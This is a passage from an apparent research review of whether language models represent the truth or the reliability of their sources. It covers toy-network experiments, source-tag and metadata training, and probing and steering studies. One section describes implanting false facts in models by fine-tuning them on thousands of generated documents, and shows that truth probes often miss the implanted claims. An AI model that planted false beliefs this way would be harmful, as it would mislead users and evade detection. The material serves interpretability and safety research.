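Ravfogel and colleagues next trained all of a one-layer network, including its attention and embeddings, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ = 0.99. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that stage it gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 even in false sequences, so it was not yet using the first pair.

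The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, of which only about 10,000 were false. At around the same time, the probability the model assigned to the correct attribute in false sequences fell. The delay makes sense, because a network cannot distinguish "France Rome" from a true sequence until it has learned to associate France with Paris.

As in the simplified network, a linear probe succeeded only after normalisation. In four out of five runs, three-layer networks computed the truth signal at the first attribute and then copied it to the second subject.

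The truth direction appeared later in training when ρ was higher, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999, when one sequence in a thousand was false. By the entropy formula in the previous section, knowing whether a sequence is true then saves only about 0.011 bits on average. Evidently, a very small benefit can be enough for the direction to form, at least in a network with little else left to learn.

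When every training sequence is true (ρ = 1), the result depends on whether training can change the attention. If the attention is fixed, the cancelling structure still forms as a by-product of learning to predict correct pairs, and the network separates true pairs from false ones even though its training data contained no false ones. If large models worked like this, they would not need unreliable text to develop a truth direction.

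However, no truth direction appears at ρ = 1 when the attention is trainable. In data without errors, "France Paris" only adds noise to the prediction of Japan's capital. Training therefore moves all the attention to the second subject, where information about the first pair is no longer available. Real models learn their attention, so this result supports the hypothesis that unreliable text matters. But Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain why a truth direction still appears with trainable attention when ρ is slightly below 1.

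They repeated the experiment with sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements about, for example, where people work or which languages they speak. They made statements false by replacing the attribute with another of the same kind. They then joined statements in pairs, both true or both false, and trained more conventional transformers with two, five or nine layers, again with ρ = 0.99. The networks first memorised the facts and later developed a truth direction. By the end of training on statements about workplaces, a linear probe on the final layer could separate true from false sequences almost perfectly.

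Each of these networks learned only one kind of fact, so the experiment does not show that a direction learned from facts about workplaces would also work for facts about languages, as a general reliability feature would have to.

#### What counts as true

In the experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, "true" means the most frequent answer. Even at ρ = 0.5, the correct attribute follows its subject about half the time, while each of the 511 wrong ones follows it about one time in a thousand. The network can therefore learn the "truth" from frequency alone, and a detector based on its truth direction would miss the most widespread falsehoods that models imitate.

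The wrong answers are also random, and further experiments by Krestnikov suggest that this randomness matters in larger models too, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When the errors in the training data were picked at random from a fixed list, the models gave the correct solution a probability about 5 percentage points above the 50% that would match the training frequencies. When the models could learn to predict which error would accompany each problem, the probability was about 7 points below 50%, although the correct solution was still more probable than the particular error that appeared in training.

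The circuit described above compares the text with a single stored answer. It is unclear how the circuit would work in a model that had learned both the correct answer and a predictable false one.

### Comparisons with large models

These experiments show that certain patterns in the training data are enough for a network to learn to represent its sources, or to separate true statements from false ones, without labels for either. They can't establish that models trained on the web do it the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their circuit as one possible mechanism and probably not the only one.

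They compared it with Pythia-6.9B, a language model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Each prompt contained several CounterFact statements, with those before the last either all true or all false. At the final statement, the researchers measured how often the model completed the fact correctly and how much more uncertain it was after false statements than after true ones. They also trained a probe to tell from the activations whether the preceding statements were true or false.

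| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

This probe comes closer than most to testing the first claim, because it targets a property of the preceding text rather than of the current statement. Its AUC of 0.83 suggests that the model carries some information about whether that text was accurate. However, the probe may partly be detecting surprise, because the wrong answers in that text are also improbable.

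The two phases are much less distinct in Pythia than in the small networks. The probe improves while the model is still memorising facts, and Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this may be because a large model keeps encountering new facts throughout training. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth direction in Pythia. The direction develops gradually across many layers, so the central step of the one-layer circuit may have no counterpart there.

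Ravfogel and colleagues ran their check on Llama 3 8B with CounterFact statements about the languages people speak. Two false statements cut the probability of the correct answer 4.55-fold compared with two true ones. A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. The researchers then tried to counteract the false context by steering. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, multiplied the difference by 3, and added it to the activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer even after false statements.

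Unlike the drop in probability, the steering result suggests that the direction separating true from false statements also influences how the model responds to a misleading context. However, the test covered only one kind of fact, and a comparison with random directions of the same size would be needed to rule out a less specific effect.

There is also evidence that large models use what they infer about an author less consistently than the small networks do. Wen and colleagues gave saved copies of OLMo3-32B, another openly released model, about a hundred unremarkable facts about a historical figure, written as questions and answers that left out the name. From about 2 trillion training tokens onwards, the model identified Hitler about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one saved copy to the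 next. If the same is true of reliability, a model could represent a source as unreliable at every stage of training and still apply that information only some of the time.

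## Training experiments that label or vary the source

The experiments on small models show that a network can learn to tell its sources apart, but not whether this affects how much it learns from each one. Several groups have tested this by labelling training text, or by changing how much of it is bad, and measuring the result. Their experiments bear only on the first claim, because none of the groups looked for a reliability feature while a model was fabricating.

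### Random strings as source labels

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a model learns more from a source that was right in the past. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, meaning they trained the existing model further, on a small dataset of their own. The dataset has six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, with most of the names replaced by random aliases.

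A "definition" in this dataset links an alias to a person. It begins with a tag, a random string of six characters that stands for a source. Suppose the reliable tag is "qwerty" and the unreliable one is "asdfgh". Training then has two stages:

1. The model sees "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and, in separate examples, questions about xyz with answers that are true of Cleopatra, such as that xyz was a queen. It also sees "asdfgh abc Socrates", but the answers about abc are false of Socrates, such as that abc lived in the UK. Each tag introduces about 1,000 people.
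2. The model sees definitions of new aliases, about 320 for each tag, and no questions about them. One of these definitions might be "asdfgh qwe Curie".

The researchers then ask the model what qwe did. If the model has learned the definition, it should answer "scientist". In the paper's illustration it answers "king", because the definition came with the unreliable tag. Had the same definition begun with "qwerty", the model would have been more likely to get Curie's profession right.

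Across 20 runs, each with different tags and aliases, the model answered questions about new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant". The differences were larger when they asked the model directly for the person's name. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because the first stage changes how the model learns in the second.

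This is good causal evidence. The tags are random strings, so any consistent difference between them must come from the first stage. The second stage contains no questions, so it doesn't reward the model for discounting a tag. The model also learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so it did not simply skip the unreliable ones.

The tag could outweigh the evidence about a particular alias. In one variation, each tag correctly indicated a definition's accuracy for only 95% of the people in the first stage. The model then absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag. When the tags were unrelated to accuracy, they did not affect how much the model absorbed the definitions.

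The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model has to know that Socrates did not live in the UK before it can notice that a definition is wrong. They also found a weak version of the effect in a very small model trained from scratch on number puzzles, so the effect does not require pretraining on web text.

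A third tag appeared only in the second stage, so the model had no evidence of its reliability. When asked for the person behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag, "qwerty". Distrust of the unreliable tag, "asdfgh", would explain why the new tag did better than that tag, but not why it did better than "qwerty". Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this result. Training on the data from both stages at once reversed the order. The experiment therefore shows that the model treats the two familiar tags differently, but it is weaker evidence for a general scale of trust on which a new source would start in the middle.

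### Junk data and the value of a label

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied sources that are useful because their facts recur, rather than because they are right, as in the previous experiment. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies, each giving details such as a person's birth date, university and employer, and estimated how many bits of this information the models stored. Without junk data in the training set, their GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

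They then made seven-eighths of the training text junk, while still showing the model each useful fact 100 times. The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people. With 200,000 useful people, the model would see each junk person only about 1.4 times on average. (The paper gives 0.2, which seems to leave out the fact that there is seven times as much junk as useful text.)

| Training text | Times each useful fact appears | Useful facts stored, compared with no junk and 100 appearances |
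|---|---|---|
| 7/8 junk | 100 | as little as 1/20 |
| 7/8 junk | 300 | about 1/3 |
| 7/8 junk | 1,000 | about 1/1.3 |
| 7/8 junk, useful text labelled | 100 | about 1/2 |
| 7/8 junk, useful text labelled | 300 | about the same |
| 7/8 junk that repeats 1,000 people | 100 | about the same |

The label was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. The figures imply that a model with 100 million parameters would go from storing about 100 million bits to as few as 5 million, and would recover to about 50 million with the label. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. They conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge.

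A likely reason is that the two kinds of biography look the same. Without a label, nothing in a biography indicates whether the person will appear 99 more times or never again, so the model uses capacity on people it will not need. Allen-Zhu and Li report that labelling each piece of junk instead also works, which suggests that the benefit comes from separating the two groups rather than endorsing the useful one.

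However, the junk biographies are as true as the useful ones. Nothing contradicts them, and they are harmful only because they contain so many different facts. The model learned which text is worth memorising, and on the web that may not be the accurate text. For example, a popular conspiracy theory is repeated on thousands of pages, while an accurate parish register may appear only once.

### Web addresses and quality scores in pretraining

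Real web pages already have a source label in their URL. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They used plain documents for the last 10% so that the model would also work without domain names. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A standard model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

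One of the ten benchmarks was TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues' test of imitated falsehoods, on which the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. However, a standard model trained on text selected for quality reached 37.8%, and Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the addresses make a model more truthful.

A web address can also go before a question. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 54.7% of commonsense questions correctly with no address, 60.9% after "www.factmonster.com", a trivia site, and 53.6% after "boards.4chan.org", an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The model has evidently learned to associate addresses with different kinds of text. But the forum address lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. Most of the difference came from the 6.2-point gain with the trivia site, whose pages are presumably both accurate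 and similar in format to the test.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the addresses with hashes, strings that identify a source but carry no readable information about it. They conclude from this and a test with topic labels that the labels mainly serve to group documents by source. As with Andreas's encyclopedia, a model could benefit from such grouping without learning which groups are reliable.

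The size of the benefit is uncertain. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. With full URLs, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. This held when the test prompts included five worked examples, but there was no noticeable gain without examples. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain with Gao and colleagues' procedure, possibly because the data, models and test software were different.

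Quality scores would seem to be a more direct way to teach a model about reliability, but Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that putting them in front of documents did not help. A follow-up, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that they can help if they are detailed enough:

| Label in front of each document | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full URL | 47.7% |
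| Quality score, whole numbers | 46.6% |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |

FineWeb-Edu had already dropped every page that scored below 3 out of 5, leaving only the scores 3, 4 and 5. A label with three values can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and presumably gives the model little information that it could not infer from the first few sentences. The two-digit scores run from 25 to 50 and can carry up to 4.7 bits. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues suggest that finer distinctions help the model represent what matters in a document. The same pattern for topics and formats supports this and suggests that the benefit is not specific to quality.

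The result changed when the label came at the end of the document, where the model had to predict it. Whole-number scores raised the average to 47.1%, compared with 46.8% for two-digit scores. The model predicted the two-digit scores very accurately, and Fan, Hashemi and colleagues suspect that it learned this task at the expense of others.

#### Quality or topic

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues trained probes to predict a document's quality score, topic and author from the models' activations. All three predictions were least accurate for the standard model. Quality predictions were most accurate for models trained with full URLs or two-digit quality scores. Training with labels therefore made some information about the source easier to read from the activations, even though the documents carried no labels during probing.

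A quality probe might succeed by detecting topic, for instance if pages about physics score higher than pages about celebrities. Two findings suggest that topic is not the whole explanation. When the scores came at the end of documents, the model trained on two-digit scores was slightly better at predicting quality but worse at predicting topic than the model trained on whole-number scores, so the two kinds of information are at least partly separate. In another experiment, where every document began with the same five meaningless tokens, the model's attention to these tokens differed between documents of low, medium and high quality but showed no clear separation by topic or format.

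So the models probably learned something about quality, but "quality" here means educational value, as estimated by a classifier trained on another language model's ratings. A clear lesson on a discredited theory could score higher than a terse but accurate table of results. All the documents in the probing test had passed the educational filter, so the test didn't measure whether the probe could distinguish a textbook from a site selling miracle cures. The probes were small three-layer neural networks, which can extract information that a linear probe would miss, so they don't show that quality corresponds to a single direction.

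### Varying the share of bad text

If training on unreliable text gives a model a reliability feature, training on more of it should make the feature clearer, at least up to a point. The closest test of this varied the amount of toxic text rather than unreliable text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the training data.

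They expected a rare concept to share its direction with other concepts, because a network has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions. They measured this as the entanglement of a feature i:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each v is a vector of length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has an entanglement of 0, one at 60 degrees to its nearest neighbour has 0.5, and one that shares a line with another has 1. In a very small transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature's entanglement fell as the feature became more common in the training data, until it was close to the average for the other features. A less entangled feature should be easier to detect, and steering along it should disturb less of what the model does.

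The larger models behaved similarly. Li, Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head (a unit within a layer that gathers information from earlier tokens) to recognise toxic statements from a separate dataset. When 4chan made up 25% of the model's training data, the probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with no 4chan data (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The average gain was small, but the number of highly accurate heads also grew, and those are the heads that matter for steering.

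The difference in steering was much larger. Without steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan data wrote more toxic text than the clean model, scoring 49.5 compared with 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. With weak steering against toxicity, its score fell to 16.3, while the clean model's fell only to 36.3. Stronger steering further reduced the models' ability to predict ordinary text, but when that ability was reduced equally in both, the 4chan model was still less toxic, scoring 8.2 compared with 19.8. The benefit began to shrink when the share of 4chan data rose above 10%.

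For toxicity, then, more toxic training data produces a somewhat clearer feature, and a direction found in text the model reads also controls text it writes. The hypothesis would predict both findings for reliability. But toxicity differs from unreliability, since an insult can be accurate and a fake medical study is usually polite. Toxicity also tends to show in the wording, whether a person or a model wrote the text, while the wording of a fabricated birthday is no different from that of a real one. Li, Chen and colleagues leave other features to future work. A direct test would replace the 4chan posts with varying amounts of well-written misinformation, then probe for reliability on unfamiliar sites and on the model's own fabrications.

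### Disclaimers and implanted facts

The simplest way to label text as unreliable is to say that it is false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a minimal version of this by replacing the random tags with "is" and "is not" and omitting the first stage. When asked for the person behind an alias, the model had learned the "is" statements better, but "is" had no advantage on questions about attributes, such as where the person lived. The model may learn to associate an alias with a name even from a negated sentence, because the two appear together. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected the same effect in their main experiment, where the model also learned the unreliable definitions to some extent.

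Most false text carries no such label. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues taught models false facts by training them on generated articles, textbook passages and reports, usually 40,000 documents per fact. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The models applied most of these facts in related tasks and defended them when challenged. When a prompt after training told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, they asserted the claims only slightly less often.

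When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, believable fictional ones or none at all, the models' beliefs also changed little. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. Direct repetition of the claim and consistency between documents mattered more than apparent credibility.

This seems to conflict with implicit meta-learning, but the conditions were very different. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained their model on about 2,000 people for whom the tag predicted whether a definition was right, then gave it one short definition of each new alias. Slocum and colleagues gave their model no such training about the institutions they cited, and they repeated each claim in thousands of documents. A learned distrust of a source may well matter when evidence is scarce but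 disappear when a claim is repeated many times. Widespread misconceptions on the web are closer to the case of heavy repetition.

#### What truth probes make of implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues also checked how the edited model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, represented the false facts. They trained a linear probe on its activations for ordinary true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The main exceptions were blatant errors, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

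The probe also classified the false fact as true when the researchers only asserted it in the prompt. These models often gave up the claim when told to reason from first principles, so the probe was partly detecting what the prompt presented as true rather than a belief the model held firmly.

A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, plus 20 facts that needed no implanting. Here the probe's training data included the implanted facts, with one of the 60 facts held out each time for testing. The probe caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended. It also missed three of the five false but conceivable claims about earlier events, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022.

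The stricter probe may be detecting the tone of the training documents rather than falsehood. When Slocum and colleagues examined it with a sparse autoencoder, they found features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The generated documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The implanted true facts were meant to control for signs of artificial text, but they would not remove a difference in tone between documents about true and false facts. If tone is the explanation, a learned claim can keep a trace of the tone of the documents it came from. That trace would be closer to a reliability feature than to a truth direction, but a well-written hoax might not leave one.

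Plausible false facts implanted in a model are an experimental version of imitated falsehoods, and a truth probe would tend to miss them. The result has little bearing on fabrications.

### Learning less without a readable label

The experiment with random tags can help determine whether a model stores the source of a claim along with the claim or only learns less from a bad source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered an explanation of the first kind, in which the model stores the tag that came with a definition and retrieves the definition only if the tag was reliable. To test this, they trained a linear probe to predict a definition's tag from the model's activations on questions about the alias.

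The probe failed in the standard format, where the tag comes before the alias, and could not even separate aliases that had been defined from those that had not. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag in both formats, so this effect does not seem to depend on a linearly readable record of the source.

The other explanation involves gradients, which specify how to change the model's weights to predict each training example better. After the first stage, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with those of the matching questions, so learning such a definition also improves the answers. Larger batches should weaken this alignment, and the effect did shrink as batches grew. But performance also fell in general, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not consider the cause settled.

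If this account is right, reliability affects how much the model learns from a sentence and may leave nothing that a detector could measure afterwards. The model must still distinguish the tags somehow while it processes a definition, since only the tag differs. The probe did not examine this stage, so a reliability feature might be active then and absent later, when the model answers from memory.

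In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the stricter probe could distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, even though models trained in this way generally acted on such claims. A model may therefore carry a detectable trace of a claim's source without a change in how much it learns from the claim, or the reverse, so evidence for one does not establish the other. The evidence for a change in learning is strong, at least in controlled experiments with explicit labels. The evidence for a feature that represents source reliability is indirect. Probes found toxicity and educational quality, which are related to reliability, but no experiment both varied the accuracy of the sources in pretraining and found a feature that tracked it.

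## What trained models encode about the credibility of what they read

Researchers controlled the data in the training experiments but rarely looked for a feature of source reliability. Other researchers take a trained model, give it text or questions that someone else wrote, and look in its activations for signs of whether the material is credible. Their results bear only on the first claim. The main difficulty is that a probe may detect only outward signs of reliability, such as a technical tone or a well-known name.

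### Predicting truthfulness from the question alone

Joshi and colleagues, who proposed the persona hypothesis, reported an early result that is now mainly of historical interest. They asked Alpaca, an assistant model from 2023, the TruthfulQA questions and used a second model to classify each answer as truthful or untruthful. They then trained linear probes to predict that label from Alpaca's activations on the question, before it had generated any of the answer.

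The best probe, at layer 17, had an F1 score of about 65%, weighted by the number of truthful and untruthful answers. If 39% of answers are truthful, as in the part of the benchmark Joshi and colleagues used for testing, a probe that always predicted "untruthful" would score about 46%. The gap in accuracy is smaller, roughly 70% compared with 61%. The F1 score rose as the probe's input included more of the question. Applying the probe at the end of the finished answer raised the score only slightly more, so most of the useful information was already in the question.

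Joshi and colleagues interpret this as the model inferring what sort of author would answer the question. But they also think the signal probably reflects the question's style or a false premise in it. A question with a false premise is harder to answer truthfully, so a probe that detected such premises would predict errors without any representation of an author. Topic alone doesn't explain the result, because the probe beat chance within five of the six largest question categories.

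They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The facts in the two sets are unrelated, so learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for instance, does not help with a question about climate. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers after different kinds of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate set of misconceptions |
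|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| Search questions (MS MARCO) | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The last two rows are controls, which show that practice in answering questions doesn't by itself make Alpaca more truthful. Truthfulness also improved on whole categories of questions that Joshi and colleagues had left out of the fine-tuning, and training on a fifth of the questions gave the full benefit. They conclude that fine-tuning moves the model towards a truthful persona it already had.

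The paper mentions a simpler explanation in a footnote. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false premise, and "no" is often the right answer. A model that had learned to contradict the question would do better in every category, including those left out of fine-tuning. The best check on this is the separate set of 83 misconceptions, where truthful fine-tuning raised the score by only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each score. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it by more than 23 points. Fine-tuning therefore does affect answers to other questions, but the evidence is better for a general tendency to give false answers than for a general tendency to give true ones.

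### The style of sound methodology

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, separated one sign of credibility from the quality it is supposed to indicate. They wrote workplace chats in which four sources discuss a number and somebody asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. The number is a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The sources are a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an internal analyst. Only the analyst's message varies in presentation, and it has six versions.

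In one test, the researchers asked six models from the Claude, Qwen, OLMo and GPT families which source they found most credible when the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

| Analyst's presentation | Example from the retention scenario | Models choosing the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | "around 75%" | 7–36% |
| Sound method, no statistics | 18 months of records on 2,400 accounts | 62–98% |
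| Sound method, valid statistics | the same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% | 78–100% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | the same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% | 76–100% |
| Misapplied method, no statistics | technical terms that don't suit the task | 16–64% |
| Misapplied method, with statistics | the same, with a measure of fit | 26–78% |

The narrow interval is impossible because a sample of 2,400 accounts leaves an uncertainty of nearly two percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 0.03 points would take millions of accounts. In the advertising scenario, the experiment's 14 regions can be split into two equal groups in 3,432 ways, so the smallest p-value such a test can produce is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reports 0.00003. In the disease scenario, the reported correlation is 0.97, but the two measurements are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

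Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on the model's estimate with a source preference index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources that take a side. An index of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the analyst. Suppose the analyst reports a retention rate of 49% and the others report 85%, 82% and 80%, which average 82.3%. If the model answers 55%, the index is (55 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3), or 0.82. In a trial like this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the analyst's interval seemed "unrealistically precise", but still estimated 52% to 55%.

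When the analyst was the only dissenter, adding valid statistics to a sound method increased the index, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much. When asked to review the analyst's retention claim by itself, the models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time but rarely noticed the impossible p-value. In the four-source chat, however, the models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of trials.

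#### What the probes found

Pradhan and Goley probed Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B at the last token of the chat. Each probe used the direction between the average activations of two groups of prompts. One probe distinguished sound methods from misapplied ones, and another distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones attached to the same description. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another.

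At layer 8, the methodology probe transferred well, with an average AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. The probe for impossible numbers stayed near chance, at 0.52 and 0.56, and a nonlinear probe did no better. The models therefore represent something about methodology that holds across retention rates, advertising and epidemiology, but they apparently have no comparable representation of whether the numbers are possible.

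The researchers ruled out length, shared vocabulary and the density of technical terms as superficial explanations for the methodology probe's result. The misapplied descriptions were shorter, but the AUC in OLMo was still 0.79 after the direction that encodes length was removed. The descriptions shared few words across scenarios. The sound description had fewer technical terms in two scenarios and more in the third.

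Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that the probe may still detect whether a method suits its task. It may instead respond to how concrete a description is. In the retention and advertising scenarios, the description of the sound method gives details of the data, such as the number of months or regions, while the description of the misapplied method mostly names techniques. Apart from the figures and an optional disclosure of interest, each scenario has only one description of each kind. A test with many of each could separate these possibilities. All of them involve outward signs of reliability that a careful fraudster could imitate.

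When the analyst's claim stood alone, probes for impossible numbers did transfer, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. However, these scores count a probe that ranks every case the wrong way round as a success. For example, a probe trained on the disease scenario and tested on the retention scenario had an AUC of 0.00, which Pradhan and Goley scored as 1.00. The ordinary AUCs average only about 0.40 for Qwen and 0.46 for OLMo. So the models encode each flaw when they see the claim in isolation, but not along a shared direction for impossible statistics. The probes may have partly detected extra decimal places, which the impossible numbers have in the retention and advertising scenarios but not in the disease one.

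In the four-source chat, a probe trained and tested on the retention scenario still detected the impossible interval in OLMo, with an AUC of 0.995. But the chat lacks a signal of invalid numbers that works across subjects.

#### Whether the model uses the signal

Pradhan and Goley also used causal tracing to test whether the analyst's presentation affects the estimate. They added random noise to the tokens of the analyst's presentation and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They measured how much of the original prediction came back:

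ρ = (E_restored − E_noisy) / (E_clean − E_noisy)

E is the average first digit of the estimate, weighted by each digit's probability. If the noise lowers E from 7 to 5 and restoring a layer raises it to 6.5, the recovery is 0.75.

In Qwen, restoring the analyst's text had a large effect in the lower layers. Around layer 50 of 64, the effect shifted to the position where the model writes its answer. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical. The presentation had a large effect when the analyst was alone but almost none when most of the others agreed with the analyst.

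This is good evidence that how the analyst describes the work affects the estimate. It is weaker evidence about the direction the methodology probe found, because the noise disrupted everything in the analyst's text. The tracing also left out the model's written reasoning, although the models gave impossible statistics almost as much weight with reasoning on as with it off.

Pradhan and Goley suggest that models learn to rely on analytical vocabulary because it is a good guide to quality in published text, whereas published statistics are almost always consistent, so pretraining offers little reward for checking them. This fits the theory of why models would track reliability at all. They also conclude that prompts can't fix the problem, because even a checklist naming the right tests produced only blanket scepticism. In their own results, however, the checklist lowered GPT-5.4's index much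 more for impossible statistics (from 0.48 to 0.26) than for valid ones (from 0.58 to 0.54).

### The reputation of news outlets

A publisher's name is a more direct clue to reliability than the style of an analysis. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied how vision-language models, which take images as well as text, respond to this clue. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles, on subjects such as a reservoir repair, under the names of eight outlets. They asked the model whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and subtracted its score for "No" from its score for "Yes".

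Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores ranged from +6.32 for the New York Times to −4.59 for the National Enquirer. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, these scores correspond to probabilities of about 99.8% and 1% for "Yes". Liao and Cao compared the scores with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets.

| Outlet | Model's credibility score | Media Bias/Fact Check (lower is more factual) |
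|---|---|---|
| New York Times | +6.32 | 1.4 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | 0.0 |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | 1.8 |
| BBC | +3.91 | 2.1 |
| Daily Mail | +1.48 | 7.1 |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | 6.0 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | 5.0 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | 8.0 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.88, but this mostly reflects the gap between the four respected outlets and the four tabloids. The model ranks the Daily Mail, the Daily Mirror and the Sun in the reverse of the website's order. The respected outlets also appeared in a broadsheet layout and the others in a tabloid one. Layout alone accounts for about 1 point of the average 5.8-point difference between the two groups, so the names matter too. Showing only an outlet's logo, without its name, also produced a strong effect.

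#### Locating and changing the signal

A probe separated respected outlets from disreputable ones perfectly at every layer, even the first, but it could have memorised the eight names. Liao and Cao therefore trained a probe to predict the credibility score and tested it on an outlet left out of its training. This probe did best at layer 19 of 28, explaining 79% of the variation in the score.

Copying the last token's activations from a Daily Mail page into the processing of a National Enquirer page had almost no effect up to layer 18, but it closed 37% of the gap between the two scores at layer 19, 54% at layer 20 and 85% at layer 21. The effect began at about the same relative depth in InternVL3-8B, a model from a different family.

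A sparse autoencoder at layer 20 contained a feature that was active for the National Enquirer and other tabloids. Adding the feature's direction to the activations for the New York Times lowered the newspaper's score by 3.63 points. Adding it also lowered the scores of respected outlets outside the original eight, such as NPR, though by less. So the model uses the direction when it judges credibility, and not just for a few names.

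Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One named its sources and cited public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet affected the score about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing. A badly sourced article under a respected outlet's name scored +1.58, and a well-sourced one under a tabloid's name scored −1.00.

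They describe this as the brand overriding the evidence. However, their question is about the news *source*, and a respected newspaper is still a credible source after one poor article. Some of the supposed override is therefore a reasonable answer to the question.

Steering reduced the gap in scores between respected outlets and tabloids on badly sourced articles by 41%, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing. The researchers steered the model only on articles from respected outlets, so the gap narrowed because those outlets' scores fell. Steering did not make the model better at weighing evidence. Prompting the model to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet worked better, reducing the gap by 89% and making the model more sensitive to sourcing.

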